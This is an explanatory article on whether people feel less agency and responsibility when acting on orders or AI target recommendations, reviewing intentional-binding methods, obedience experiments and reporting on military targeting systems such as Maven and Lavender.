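# Reduced sense of agency when people act on orders or automated suggestions

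## What the sense of agency is, and why it matters for decisions to kill

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People seldom notice it, but someone who turns on a tap feels that they made the water run. Psychologists have found that this experience can weaken when a person acts on someone else's order or when a machine takes over part of a task. Armed forces now use software that proposes targets for people to approve, which raises the question of whether those people feel that they caused the resulting deaths.

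*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American strike in Syria in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha, and most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to military imagery, detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm labourers. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

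The software found the vehicle, the commander decided to strike it, and helicopters fired on it. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which people can experience such an act as their own. Decision-level agency is the experience of forming an intention and committing to it, action-level agency is the experience of moving one's own body, and outcome-level agency is the experience of producing an effect outside the body. A commander who gives the order aloud has full control over the speaking, but may not experience the choice of that vehicle or the killing of two men as his or her own act. Most experiments concern outcomes such as tones and lights, and according to Kong there is almost no research on the decision level.

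The answer matters because militaries rely on the judgment of the person who approves an attack. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says US military leaders maintain that there will always be a human in the loop. The written policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which to Manson implies something more like supervision. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Part of the difficulty is speed, and another part may be psychological. An officer who feels that approval is a formality might check less carefully or hold back less often. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) suggests that losing the sense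 of agency could be a form of moral disengagement, which would disrupt how people regulate their own behaviour. This possibility needs evidence of its own.

Evidence from real strikes is hard to get. Maven's part at Barisha became public only in 2026, in Manson's book on the programme, and Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) notes that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by its algorithms remains classified. Sometimes the military itself doesn't know whether a strike involved AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two statements by a military spokesperson about a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had no way of knowing whether this was one of the strikes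 an official had described as AI-assisted. Without records of which strikes involved the software, nobody can compare how officers felt with and without it, so much of the argument has to rely on laboratory work.

### Feeling that one did it, and judging that one did

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, distinguish two levels of the experience. The feeling of agency is the automatic, unreflective sense of being the one who acted. The judgement of agency is a belief about who acted, based partly on that feeling and partly on context, background beliefs and social norms. Someone alone in a room who hears a vase smash behind them may have no feeling of having knocked it over but still conclude that they must have.

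According to the comparator model, an influential account of how the sense of agency arises, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and uses it to predict what the senses will register next. The brain treats an event as self-caused if the sensation matches the prediction, and as coming from outside if it doesn't.

A comparator cannot fully explain the sense of agency. In the "helping hands" experiment, participants kept their arms still while another person's hands moved where their own would normally appear. Participants felt more agency over those hands when they heard each movement announced beforehand, even though they had sent no command that a comparator could use to predict the movement. Synofzik and colleagues conclude that the brain combines many cues, available before and after the act, and gives the most weight to whichever are reliable at the time.

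An officer's approval takes effect later and somewhere else, so on this account predictions from the officer's own movements would contribute little to the sense of agency. Most of it would have to come from what the officer knew, intended and afterwards saw. Distance alone therefore doesn't show that the officer feels no authorship, since the participants in the borrowed-hands experiment felt some even though they did nothing.

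Mariano, Kuster and colleagues (2024) studied both levels in *How aging shapes our sense of agency*. Participants pressed a button that lit a bulb on a screen 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. On other trials, an experimenter pushed the participant's finger down. Participants then rated how far they had produced the light, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). At the shortest delay, young adults averaged 4.56 when they pressed the button themselves and 2.16 when the experimenter pushed their finger. Those ratings are judgements of agency. To gauge the feeling of agency, Mariano and colleagues also asked how long the delay had seemed, since a voluntary action and its effect tend to seem closer in time than they are (intentional binding).

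Bayne and Pacherie draw a slightly different distinction in *Narrators and comparators* (2007). They trace the experience of agency to the low-level mechanisms that produce action, and hold that a person's story about who they are helps to explain their judgements of agency. If they are right, a soldier's picture of himself as someone who carries out lawful orders could change what he says about a killing without changing his experience of doing it.

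### Why responsibility needs its own words

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person reports feeling. Moral responsibility is about whether others may rightly blame or praise the person, and legal responsibility is about whether a court may hold them to account.

In his essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Suppose the driver could not have braked in time. He caused the death, but he would truthfully say that he did not control what happened. He will probably still feel responsible in a way that a passenger in the same cab will not. Nobody should blame him, and in most legal systems he has committed no crime. A person can therefore feel strongly responsible without being morally or legally responsible.

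AI targeting could produce the opposite case, an officer who is fully responsible but feels little responsibility. Pagliari and colleagues write that a reliable sense of agency is essential for attributing moral and legal responsibility. That is plausible for how people come to hold themselves responsible, but it goes too far as a claim about what courts may decide. A tribunal can convict someone who felt like a spectator, and under the law on superior orders, guilt depends on what the soldier knew and how plainly unlawful the order was.

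### Four situations that differ in who chooses and who acts

People who argue about machines and killing need to distinguish at least four situations, but they often cite findings about obedience and about autopilots as if both concerned the same one.

When someone obeys an order, another person picks the action and has the authority to demand it. The person obeying still moves their own hand and can refuse, but may face consequences for refusing. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which people had a weaker sense of agency under coercive instructions than when they chose freely. The people giving the orders also had a reduced sense of agency.

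The best-known idea about this situation is older than any of those measurements. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter instruct volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. He later proposed that a person who enters a hierarchy can pass into an "agentic state": they come to see themselves as the instrument of someone else's wishes, and feel responsible *to* the authority but no longer *for* what the authority has them do. (The word is confusing here, since Milgram's "agentic" person is somebody else's agent and has, if anything, a weaker sense of agency.)

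Milgram mainly measured what volunteers did, by recording how far up the scale of shocks each one went before refusing. A volunteer might have continued because the act no longer felt like his, or because he obeyed even though it still did and he felt wretched about it. Many sweated, trembled and protested as they continued. Milgram asked volunteers afterwards to divide up the responsibility, but by then they had their own behaviour to explain, and their answers could not show what pressing the switch had felt like.

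*Carrying out a machine's choice* means that a computer selects an action and a person must perform it. The person has lost the same choice as someone under orders, but there need not be an authority figure to please or fear. Comparing the two situations would help show whether a drop in the sense of agency comes from losing the choice or from pressure by another person. Losing options seems to have some effect by itself. In one study that Pagliari and colleagues describe, participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number, and weakest when they had only one option.

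Automated decision support gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. How much control they have in practice depends a good deal on whether they have the time, knowledge and standing to disagree. How they see the system may also matter. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites research in which people who saw more agency in an AI system tended to feel less of their own, even when their actual control had not changed.

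A person watching a machine act neither chooses nor moves, but may hold a veto. With a veto, letting the machine continue is a decision. According to Kong, a person can experience deliberately refraining as their own choice.

An operator can be in several of these situations at once. If a superior orders the unit to work through a list of targets proposed by a machine, the operator is both following orders and taking advice.

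### Levels of automation

Engineers describe the division of labour between person and machine by the level of automation, meaning how many steps of a task the machine performs. In a strike, detecting is finding the vehicle, deciding is choosing to attack it, preparing covers matters such as picking an aircraft, and executing is setting the attack in motion. Published scales differ in their steps. A simplified version looks like this:

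| Arrangement | Detects | Decides | Prepares | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic detection | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Decision support | Machine | Person, with a recommendation | Person or machine | Person |
| Carrying out a machine's choice | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Watching a machine act | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

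Obeying an order has no row, because the scale divides work between people and machines and ignores who commands whom.

Only some results fit a steady decline in the sense of agency from the top of the table to the bottom. One is from a flight-simulator study that Pagliari and colleagues review, in which participants reported less agency over an avoidance manoeuvre as automation increased from full manual control to observation only.

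People sometimes feel more agency when they have less control. In one game, players moved a dot while a computer ignored their wrong commands. When a response delay made the game very hard, players felt more agency with this help than when the computer executed every command. They performed better with the help and seem to have taken some of the credit. The table records only who does what, so the sense of agency has to be measured separately.

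### Where target nomination fits

Target nomination is a system's proposal that a person, place or object be considered for attack, subject to human approval. In the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, computer-vision models mark a possible target in live video with a yellow box. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the user then selects the target and compares the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, with an algorithm to rank them. The user then orders the strike and monitors the result. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Approval can also be split between people. With Israel's Gospel software, an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer places it in a target bank,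 according to the NZ Herald.

Formally, all this is advice, and it fits the table's decision-support row best, though the machine also does some of the preparing. Citing reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of the six points where a human took part in the decision cycle, and that at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

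However, a person who is meant to treat a machine's output as advice can end up mostly carrying out its choice. Lavender, another Israeli system, scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. An intelligence officer identified as B. told the magazine +972 about spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to a fuller quotation in Common Dreams, B. checked only that the target was a man, and bombing was then permitted, subject to a review of collateral damage. The officers who spoke to +972 are unnamed, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The Conversation reported the Israeli military's position that analysts must examine each target independently. If B.'s account is accurate, B. could reject a target but had almost no information on which to base that decision.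 To tell whether such an officer was taking advice or carrying out the machine's choice, one would need to know how long the checks took and how often they ended in a refusal.

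## How the experience is measured, and whether the measures can be trusted

Timing an officer's checks and counting the refusals would show how the officer used the machine, but not whether the officer felt like the author of the result. Psychologists measure that feeling in two main ways. They ask people to rate it, or they ask about something seemingly unrelated to agency, such as when a key press and a tone occurred, and infer the feeling from the errors people make. Much of the research on orders and automation uses the second method, so its value depends on whether those errors reflect a sense of agency.

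### The clock experiment

The indirect method goes back to *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine people watched an on-screen clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks of trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked, then reported where the hand had been when they pressed. In others, they reported its position when they heard a tone played by the computer. These baseline blocks measured each person's usual error in timing each event when it occurred alone.

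Haggard and colleagues then had the key press trigger the tone after 250 milliseconds, and participants reported the time of either the press or the tone. On average, they placed the press 15 ms later than in the baseline blocks and the tone 46 ms earlier, so the perceived gap between them shrank by 61 ms.

To check whether any two events in quick succession would have the same effect, the team repeated the test with an involuntary movement. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse through the scalp, made the participant's right hand twitch, and the tone followed 250 ms later. The perceived gap grew. A sham pulse over another part of the head, which made a click but moved nothing, barely changed the perceived gap.

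| Event before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch from TMS | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click of the sham pulse | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

Haggard and colleagues named the shrinking gap intentional binding. They proposed that the brain has a specific mechanism for linking deliberate actions to their effects, and speculated that the growing gap reflects an opposite mental process that separates events we could not have caused.

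In a second experiment, 12 students pressed a key and heard a tone after 250, 450 or 650 ms. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 ms respectively. When the delays came in random order, the shift was 32 ms at the shortest delay and disappeared at the longer ones. Binding therefore depended heavily on timing and predictability, even though every press was voluntary, and it faded within two thirds of a second. Some later experiments have found binding over longer delays, but only up to a few seconds, while a bomb can take minutes to arrive. This method therefore can't measure an officer's binding to a real strike, and the laboratory results apply to strikes only by analogy.

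### Estimating the interval

The clock method needs separate blocks for each event and a lot of trials. Interval estimation is simpler. A participant presses a key, hears a tone, and says how long the delay seemed, usually in milliseconds. The researcher varies the true delay so that people cannot just repeat one number, and calculates:

binding = true interval − estimated interval

Suppose the true delays are 200, 500 and 800 ms, used equally often, for an average of 500 ms. If a participant's estimates average 370 ms in a free-choice condition, binding is 500 − 370 = 130 ms. If they average 437 ms when someone else dictates the action, binding is 63 ms. The researcher would interpret the 67 ms reduction in binding as a weaker feeling of agency.

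Papers differ in the sign they use for binding. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) subtracts the true interval from the estimate, so the participant above would score −130 and −63, and a higher number means less binding. *Mobile App–Based Tracking of Daily Explicit and Implicit Sense of Agency* (Shirai, Sugisaki and colleagues, 2026) uses positive numbers for binding. Other researchers give only the raw estimates, where shorter means more agency.

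The size of a binding score, which is the actual delay minus the estimated delay, means very little by itself. In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) had people estimate delays in virtual reality that averaged 467 ms. When a virtual button went down with no hand near it, the average estimate was 308 ms, a binding score of 159 ms. When participants pressed the button themselves, the average estimate was 271 ms, a score of 196 ms. Only the 37 ms difference between the two conditions could be due to acting. In a later experiment with much the same equipment and the same delays, people who pressed the button gave an average estimate of 378 ms, a score of 89 ms. That is about half the score of the first group, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had half the sense of agency.

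Estimates of the delay also drift towards the middle of the range people have been hearing, so they overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones. The drift increases when people are unsure, so a condition that merely confuses them could appear to change their sense of agency.

The clock has a different weakness. As *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* points out, it turns a question about time into a question about place. People who have to say where a fast-moving hand was tend to report a position nearer to wherever their attention went, and a tone or a key press attracts attention. Siebertz and Jansen (2025), in *Is the temporal binding effect in the Libet clock-task based in spatial working memory?*, describe an experiment by Schwarz and Weller in which the clock hand changed colour shortly before or after the event that people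 had to time. Reports shifted towards the colour change, although no one had caused or intended it. (The "Libet clock" takes its name from Benjamin Libet, who used it in the 1980s to time people's intentions.)

In *Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency*, Siebertz and Jansen (2022) gave both flawed methods, the clock and interval estimation, to the same people and found evidence that the two rest on different processes. The clock method itself measures two separate shifts in perceived time, typically 10 to 20 ms for the action and 40 to 90 ms for the effect. Each shift is fairly stable for a given person within a session, but people with a large shift in one do not tend to have a large shift in the other. Interval estimation combines the two shifts into a single measure.

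Small changes in procedure also affect the results. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with delays from 200 to 2,600 ms. Some participants typed an estimate of the delay, and others reproduced it by pressing the space bar twice. The two groups' results showed different and often opposite patterns, so whether binding appeared at all could depend on how people reported the delay. The researchers had to exclude about a third of their 210 participants, which suggests the task is hard to run online.

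### Why an action and its effect seem closer together

Haggard and colleagues suggested that motor prediction contributes to binding because the brain's prediction of the tone makes the tone seem to occur earlier. This fits the TMS result, since the brain has no command of its own from which to predict the tone when the twitch is triggered from outside. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012) noted in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* that earlier comparisons had not separated control over when an effect happens from prediction of which effect it will be. They did so and found that predicting which effect would follow made no difference to binding. Control over the timing might still matter, but the detailed prediction that the comparator model describes does not seem to.

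A second explanation is cue combination. In *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013) set out the idea that when the senses are imprecise, the brain uses the time of the press as evidence about the time of the tone, and vice versa. The perceived time is an average weighted by how reliable each cue is, and the calculation does not include will or intention. If a tone comes 250 ms after a press, and the tone's own signal gets 82% of the weight and the press gets 18%, the person will place the tone at 0.82 × 250 = 205 ms. That is 45 ms too early, which is close to what Haggard and colleagues observed.

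The account predicts that a person who senses the press very precisely will shift its perceived time less and the tone's more, so the two shifts should be negatively related. If an internal clock instead slows down after a voluntary action, the shifts should rise and fall together. Siebertz and Jansen found neither relation. They then tested their own idea, that the two clock positions interfere with each other in spatial memory, but found no conclusive evidence for it.

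According to a third group of theories, binding comes from inferring cause and effect. The psychologist Marc Buehner has argued since 2009 that people perceive two events as closer in time when they believe one caused the other, whether the cause is a person's action or a machine. He found binding when the cause was purely mechanical. He and a colleague also found no binding when people acted intentionally but their action did not cause the event that followed.

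Bayesian models describe this mathematically. The observer starts with a belief about how likely the press and the tone are to share a cause, and an expectation of how quickly such a cause takes effect. The observer then compares these with the sensed gap between the press and the tone, allowing for the uncertainty in each signal. The more likely a common cause seems, the more the perceived times shift to fit the expected delay.

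This could even explain the TMS result, which at first looks like the best evidence for intention. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) treats the twitch as a cause of the tone, just like the voluntary press, and predicts that both perceived gaps will move towards the same expected delay. Whether a gap shrinks or grows then depends on where it started, and people sense a twitch late, so its gap starts out shorter. Going by the baseline errors in the original data, a press and a tone experienced separately would seem 259 ms apart, and a twitch and a tone only 182 ms. When the events occurred together, the first gap shrank to 198 ms and the second grew to 240 ms. The model predicts that the two gaps should meet, which they did not, but with only nine participants this is weak evidence against it.

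None of these three theories, in its simple form, explains why an order should affect binding. Someone who presses a key on command sends the same kind of signal to the hand as someone who presses it freely, and causes the tone just as surely. If binding does drop under orders, the order must have changed something else, perhaps the person's belief about who is causing the outcome, or only how closely they were paying attention.

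### Does binding need an intention?

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, tried to remove the intention while keeping everything else the same. Volunteers wore headsets that showed a virtual hand and button. In the active condition, they pressed the button and the virtual hand copied the movement. In the fake-hand condition, they kept still, watched the virtual hand press the button, and felt the same tap on the finger. In the no-hand condition, the button went down by itself. A tone followed each time, and the volunteers estimated the delay.

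Binding was as strong with the fake hand as with a real press, and both differed from the no-hand condition. Co-author Anil Seth describes two follow-ups in a NeuroBanter blog post, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). In one, people reported more agency when they had really pressed the button, so the ratings reflected a difference that binding had not. In the other, the team repeated the main comparison in augmented reality and got the same result. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that anyone who links binding to agency must first show an effect beyond what ordinary perception of cause and effect would produce.

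Wiesing and Zimmermann, who defend the role of intention, could not reproduce this. They ran three experiments with 26 people in each and found every time that people judged the delay shorter after pressing the button themselves than after watching a fake hand press it. Their average estimates, in milliseconds, were:

| Experiment | Own press | Fake hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: each delay in its own block | 271 | 335 | 308 |
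| 2: delays in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| 3: random order, with recordings of the participant's own movements | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that drift towards the middle of the range had hidden the difference in the original study, so they presented the delays in blocks to reduce that drift. The blocks did not measurably reduce it, and the difference appeared even without them, so the disagreement between the two laboratories remains unexplained. They tentatively suggest that the hand tracking in the original study was less precise, which is possible.

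Even if they are right, their result doesn't isolate intention, because a person watching a fake hand not only has no intention to press but also makes no movement and feels nothing from the muscles. A better comparison is with someone whose finger is moved for them. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) describes an experiment in which people either pressed a key to switch on a virtual light bulb or had an experimenter push their finger down on the key. A cue made each event about equally predictable. The experiment found no evidence that binding differed between the two, though both produced more binding than merely watching. Siebertz and Jansen cite a similar result by Kirsch and colleagues, who used a motor to move the button and the finger.

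Much of the perceived shortening of the interval may therefore come from moving the body, whether or not the movement is willed. Touch alone does not seem to be enough. In *Studying the sense of agency in the absence of motor movement*, Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021) gave people a brief tap on the finger followed by a sound, and the interval between the two seemed longer than it was. This lengthening was weaker when people could anticipate the tap.

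Defenders have some evidence that the shift of the action, unlike the shift of the tone, depends on intention. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (2024), the perceived time of the action differed between voluntary movements and movements produced by electrical stimulation of the muscles. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a single volunteer with a brain-machine interface, which detected the intention to move and then stimulated the hand. When the researchers triggered the hand at arbitrary times instead, the volunteer perceived the movement as happening 171 ms later than when he or she had intended it, but the perceived time of the tone did not change. If this holds up in more people, interval estimation is a poor tool for detecting intention, because the larger and less relevant shift of the tone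 would mask the shift of the action.

Seghezzi and colleagues probably give the best general defence. They grant that binding can occur whenever people associate two events, and claim only that voluntary action adds to it. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found effects of both intentional action and other factors, notably predictability. Their position is sensible, but much weaker than the one Haggard and colleagues started from. It requires a researcher who sees binding change to show that the change was in the part that voluntary action adds.

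In experiments on orders, a participant who obeys still presses the key, so movement, touch and the causal link to the outcome stay the same whether or not the choice was free. Suzuki and colleagues' objection therefore has less force against this comparison than against the usual one between acting and watching. It is still unclear whether choice, as distinct from intention, affects binding at all, because the evidence is mixed. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) contrasts one experiment in which people with more options showed more binding with another in which choice changed people's ratings but not their binding.

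### When binding and ratings disagree

If binding measured the same experience that people report, people with stronger binding should report more agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested this with tones triggered either by a participant's key press or by a computer. They also measured sensory attenuation, the tendency for sounds to seem fainter to the person who produced them. Binding and attenuation both appeared, as in earlier work, but they did not correlate significantly with each other, and neither correlated with what people said about their agency.

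The usual reply is that binding and ratings shouldn't be expected to correlate, because binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgement of agency, and these can differ. This is reasonable, but it risks making the claim unfalsifiable, since agreement between the measures counts as confirmation and disagreement is taken to show only that there are two levels. To avoid this, defenders need to say in advance which manipulations should change binding and which should change ratings. The reply also doesn't explain why binding would fail to correlate with sensory attenuation, which is supposed to measure the same automatic level. Seghezzi and colleagues acknowledge that some studies find a positive correlation between binding and ratings, while others find a weak one or none.

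Shirai and colleagues followed 100 adults in Japan for three months through a phone app and collected 13,391 pairs of ratings and binding measurements. They found no significant association between the two. Differences between people accounted for 77% of the variation in the ratings but only 2% of the variation in binding, so a single binding score did little to distinguish one person from another. The lack of association may reflect the design, because the ratings concerned life in general ("I am in full control of what I do"), and a general belief about one's life need not match the timing of one tap. The app's version of the clock task was also unusual, since people tapped to start the clock and then judged when it changed colour. Still, the results are discouraging for researchers who want to use binding to compare individuals.

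Seghezzi and colleagues had online players act as farmers and learn by trial and error how long to wait before harvesting a crop. Players usually won a penny if they pressed at the right time and lost one if they didn't. A tone followed each press after 300, 600 or 900 ms, and players estimated that delay before they learned the outcome of the harvest. Their binding fell as they settled on a waiting time. One would expect the opposite, because people generally report more control as they get better at a task.

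The fall in binding appeared across four experiments, but only when the feedback was lenient and steady and the tone had no bearing on the harvest. Seghezzi and colleagues suggest that the processes behind agency may fade once experience guides the action and the player no longer learns anything from the tone. A sceptic would say that binding doesn't track control. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, partly because they include no ratings from the same players to compare with the timing. Either way, the result is a warning for anyone studying automation, where people usually complete many similar trials and binding could fall because they are getting used to the task, not because of the machine.

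Toida raises a different problem in the theoretical paper *Forced Yet Free*. Magicians use "forcing" to steer a spectator to a particular card while leaving the impression of a free choice. In one version, the criss-cross force, the spectator cuts the deck anywhere, but the cut has no effect on which card the magician reveals. In experiments, many people don't notice this and report that they controlled the outcome. In another version, the magician makes one card easier to reach. The spectator really does compare the cards and pick one, but the magician has made that card more likely to be chosen.

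Toida argues that binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, so it cannot show whether a person experiences the choice behind the action as their own. Few researchers ever said that it could, but this limit matters for the study of targeting software, which acts mostly on the choice. An officer who picks the top target on a ranked list presses the button and causes the strike in the same way as one who found the target unaided, so their binding might be identical. Toida also cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which an AI system steered conversations towards a set goal and participants still reported relatively high agency, so ratings may miss the influence as well.

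### What people's answers can show

Ratings have the great advantage of measuring the sense of agency directly. Unlike timing tasks, they let researchers ask separately about the decision, the movement and the outcome, and about events that happen an hour later and a hundred miles away.

People can have reasons to report more or less control than they felt. Kong warns that strategic or reflective processes may influence ratings. For example, a participant who has just hurt someone on instruction may play down their control to avoid blame, or exaggerate it because they think a decent person should own up to what they did. Because the bias can go either way, researchers cannot assume that ratings are too low and correct for it. One partial check is to ask about harmless outcomes as well. If people also report less control over a neutral tone when they follow instructions, blame avoidance is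 a less likely explanation. Anonymous answers also help, because they give participants less reason to make excuses.

The wording of the questions matters at least as much. Shirai and colleagues calculated an agency score by adding up answers to three items, one about control, one about planning, and one that read "I am completely responsible for everything that results from my actions." People who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others, so the total is a consistent measure of someone's general outlook. But the answers can differ for a particular act. Williams's lorry driver would score low on control and high on responsibility, and the total would hide that difference. Toida makes a similar point about choice. "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided" are separate statements, and a magician's spectator can sincerely affirm all three when the last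 is false.

The timing of the question also matters. Toida cites work in which people performed nearly identical actions but gave different ratings depending on whether they were then told they had succeeded or failed. An officer who learns that a strike killed the wrong man might report less control because of that outcome, regardless of the software's role. Asking before the result is known avoids this problem, but the answer then doesn't measure how much control the officer feels over the death.

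### How to read the results on orders and machines

These problems apply to the experiments in which people harm someone on orders, the flight simulations with an autopilot, and the simulated strikes in which cadets receive advice from a machine. For binding, the relevant figure is the difference between two conditions in the same experiment with the same delays. But the conditions may also differ in other ways. A person who waits for an instruction may be listening to someone, may know sooner which key to press, and may press it at a less convenient moment. Any of these could change a time estimate without affecting the feeling of agency.

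If binding falls but ratings don't change, something about how people processed the action and its effect has changed, possibly the feeling of agency. It would be wrong to report that participants "felt less responsible", because they didn't say so. If only the ratings fall, people have changed their view of their own part, or at least what they are willing to say about it. The lower ratings may be accurate, since someone who had no choice is right to report less control, and binding may not be sensitive to choice anyway.

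A fall in both the timing measure and people's reports of control is better evidence of reduced agency than a fall in either alone, particularly if the experimenters predicted it and asked about agency before participants knew the outcome. It still doesn't prove a single underlying change, since an unpredictable machine could disrupt people's timing and also give them a good reason to say they were not in control. If neither measure changes, the strength of the evidence depends on the sample size, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference when effects are 30 to 60 ms and the estimates are this noisy.

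These are all comparisons between averages. A single binding score is such weak evidence about the person who produced it that no inquiry could use one to establish what a particular officer felt when approving a particular target. The inquiry would have to ask the officer and weigh the answer like any other testimony from someone with something to lose.

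## Experiments in which people are ordered to harm someone

More than fifty years after Milgram's experiments, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, ran a milder version in which the harm was real, unlike in Milgram's. They used interval estimation to test whether people's sense of agency changed when they obeyed orders.

### Taking money and giving shocks

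The researchers recruited 60 female students in pairs of strangers. Each pair sat face to face with a keyboard between them. One woman, the agent, pressed the keys, and the other was the "victim". They swapped roles halfway through, so each could harm the other and be harmed.

For some pairs the harm was financial. One key took 5p from the victim and gave it to the agent, and another transferred no money. For the other pairs, one key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent 5p, and the other did neither. The agent could see the shock make the victim's hand twitch. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the agent pressed either key, and she wrote down how long the delay had seemed.

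In the free-choice condition, agents decided for themselves whether to do harm on each of 60 trials, while the experimenter looked away. In the coercive condition, the experimenter stood beside the agent, watched her, and told her before each press what to do. Nobody threatened the agents, so "coercive" here means only that the experimenter gave them orders. Two control conditions involved no money or shocks. In one, the agent pressed a key whenever she liked. In the other, the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down.

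When agents chose freely, they did harm on slightly more than half the trials on average, though some never took money and others took it every time. They estimated the delay at 370 ms on average when they chose freely and 437 ms under orders. Caspar and colleagues interpreted the 67 ms difference as a weaker feeling of agency under orders. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those made when the experimenter moved the agent's finger.

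A second experiment, which used only shocks and had 20 usable participants, gave a similar result: 366 ms for free choices and 424.5 ms under orders. This time the agents wore scalp electrodes, and after the session they rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they had felt in each condition.

| Condition | Felt responsibility | Auditory N1 (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 86.9% | −10.70 |
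| Under orders | 34.8% | −8.15 |
| Own press, no consequences | 56.2% | −11.11 |
| Finger moved by the experimenter | 17.9% | −9.99 |

The auditory N1 is a dip in the brain's electrical activity about a tenth of a second after a sound. The N1 to the tone was about a quarter weaker when people followed orders than when they chose freely, even though the tones were identical. Caspar and colleagues concluded that the brain processes the outcome of an action less when a person is obeying orders.

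This may be true, but the N1 does not simply track agency. If it did, it should have been weakest when the experimenter moved the agent's finger, since the agent then had no control, but it was significantly weaker under orders. Something else about taking orders probably contributed, perhaps the effort of attending to the experimenter as well as the tone.

Felt responsibility fell by 52 points, a far larger effect than the change in timing. But the agents gave these ratings after the session, so they may have been excusing themselves. The timing result is less likely to reflect such excuses, and it led Caspar and colleagues to argue that people who say they were "only obeying orders" may be describing a real difference in what they experienced as they acted.

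### Harmless orders, and responsibility that remains

Caspar and colleagues found that agents' estimates became longer under orders, whether the experimenter told them to harm the victim or to leave the victim alone. If the agents were distancing themselves from something they were ashamed of, orders should have had more effect on the trials in which they hurt someone, but neither experiment showed a significant difference.

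The effect therefore seems to come from taking orders in general. This makes blame avoidance a less likely explanation, because people don't need an excuse for not giving a shock. It also means that the experiments are not evidence of a loss of agency specific to harm. When Caspar and colleagues looked at harm by itself, participants in the financial group gave shorter estimates when they took money (352 ms) than when they did not (375 ms), which is usually interpreted as slightly more agency over the harmful act.

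Agents in the study by Caspar and colleagues reported about twice as much responsibility when they followed orders (34.8%) as when the experimenter pushed their finger (17.9%). The timing measure did not show this difference. Caspar and colleagues could therefore say that obedience resembled passive movement in some ways, but most of their participants evidently thought that following an order was still partly their own doing.

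### What else differed between the conditions

The two conditions differed in more than the freedom to choose. The free-choice condition always came first, because the researchers did not want the experimenter's orders to influence the agents' later choices. But Seghezzi and colleagues found with their farming game that binding can weaken as people get used to a task, so practice might explain some of the drop in the coercive condition.

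Agents under orders also had to listen to an instruction before each press, and the experimenter stood over them only in that condition. Either difference could have divided their attention and affected their time estimates. Swapping roles also meant that the "free" choices were partly retaliation or imitation, since women in the first experiment who had received many shocks as victims went on to give many as agents.

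*Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) addressed most of these problems. The same few researchers ran most of these experiments, but this team, at Utrecht University, had no part in the original work. During the pandemic, they met participants in an online call, explained the financial game and left. Recorded instructions replaced the experimenter, the victim was fictitious, and participants were always the agent. Half began with free choices and half with orders.

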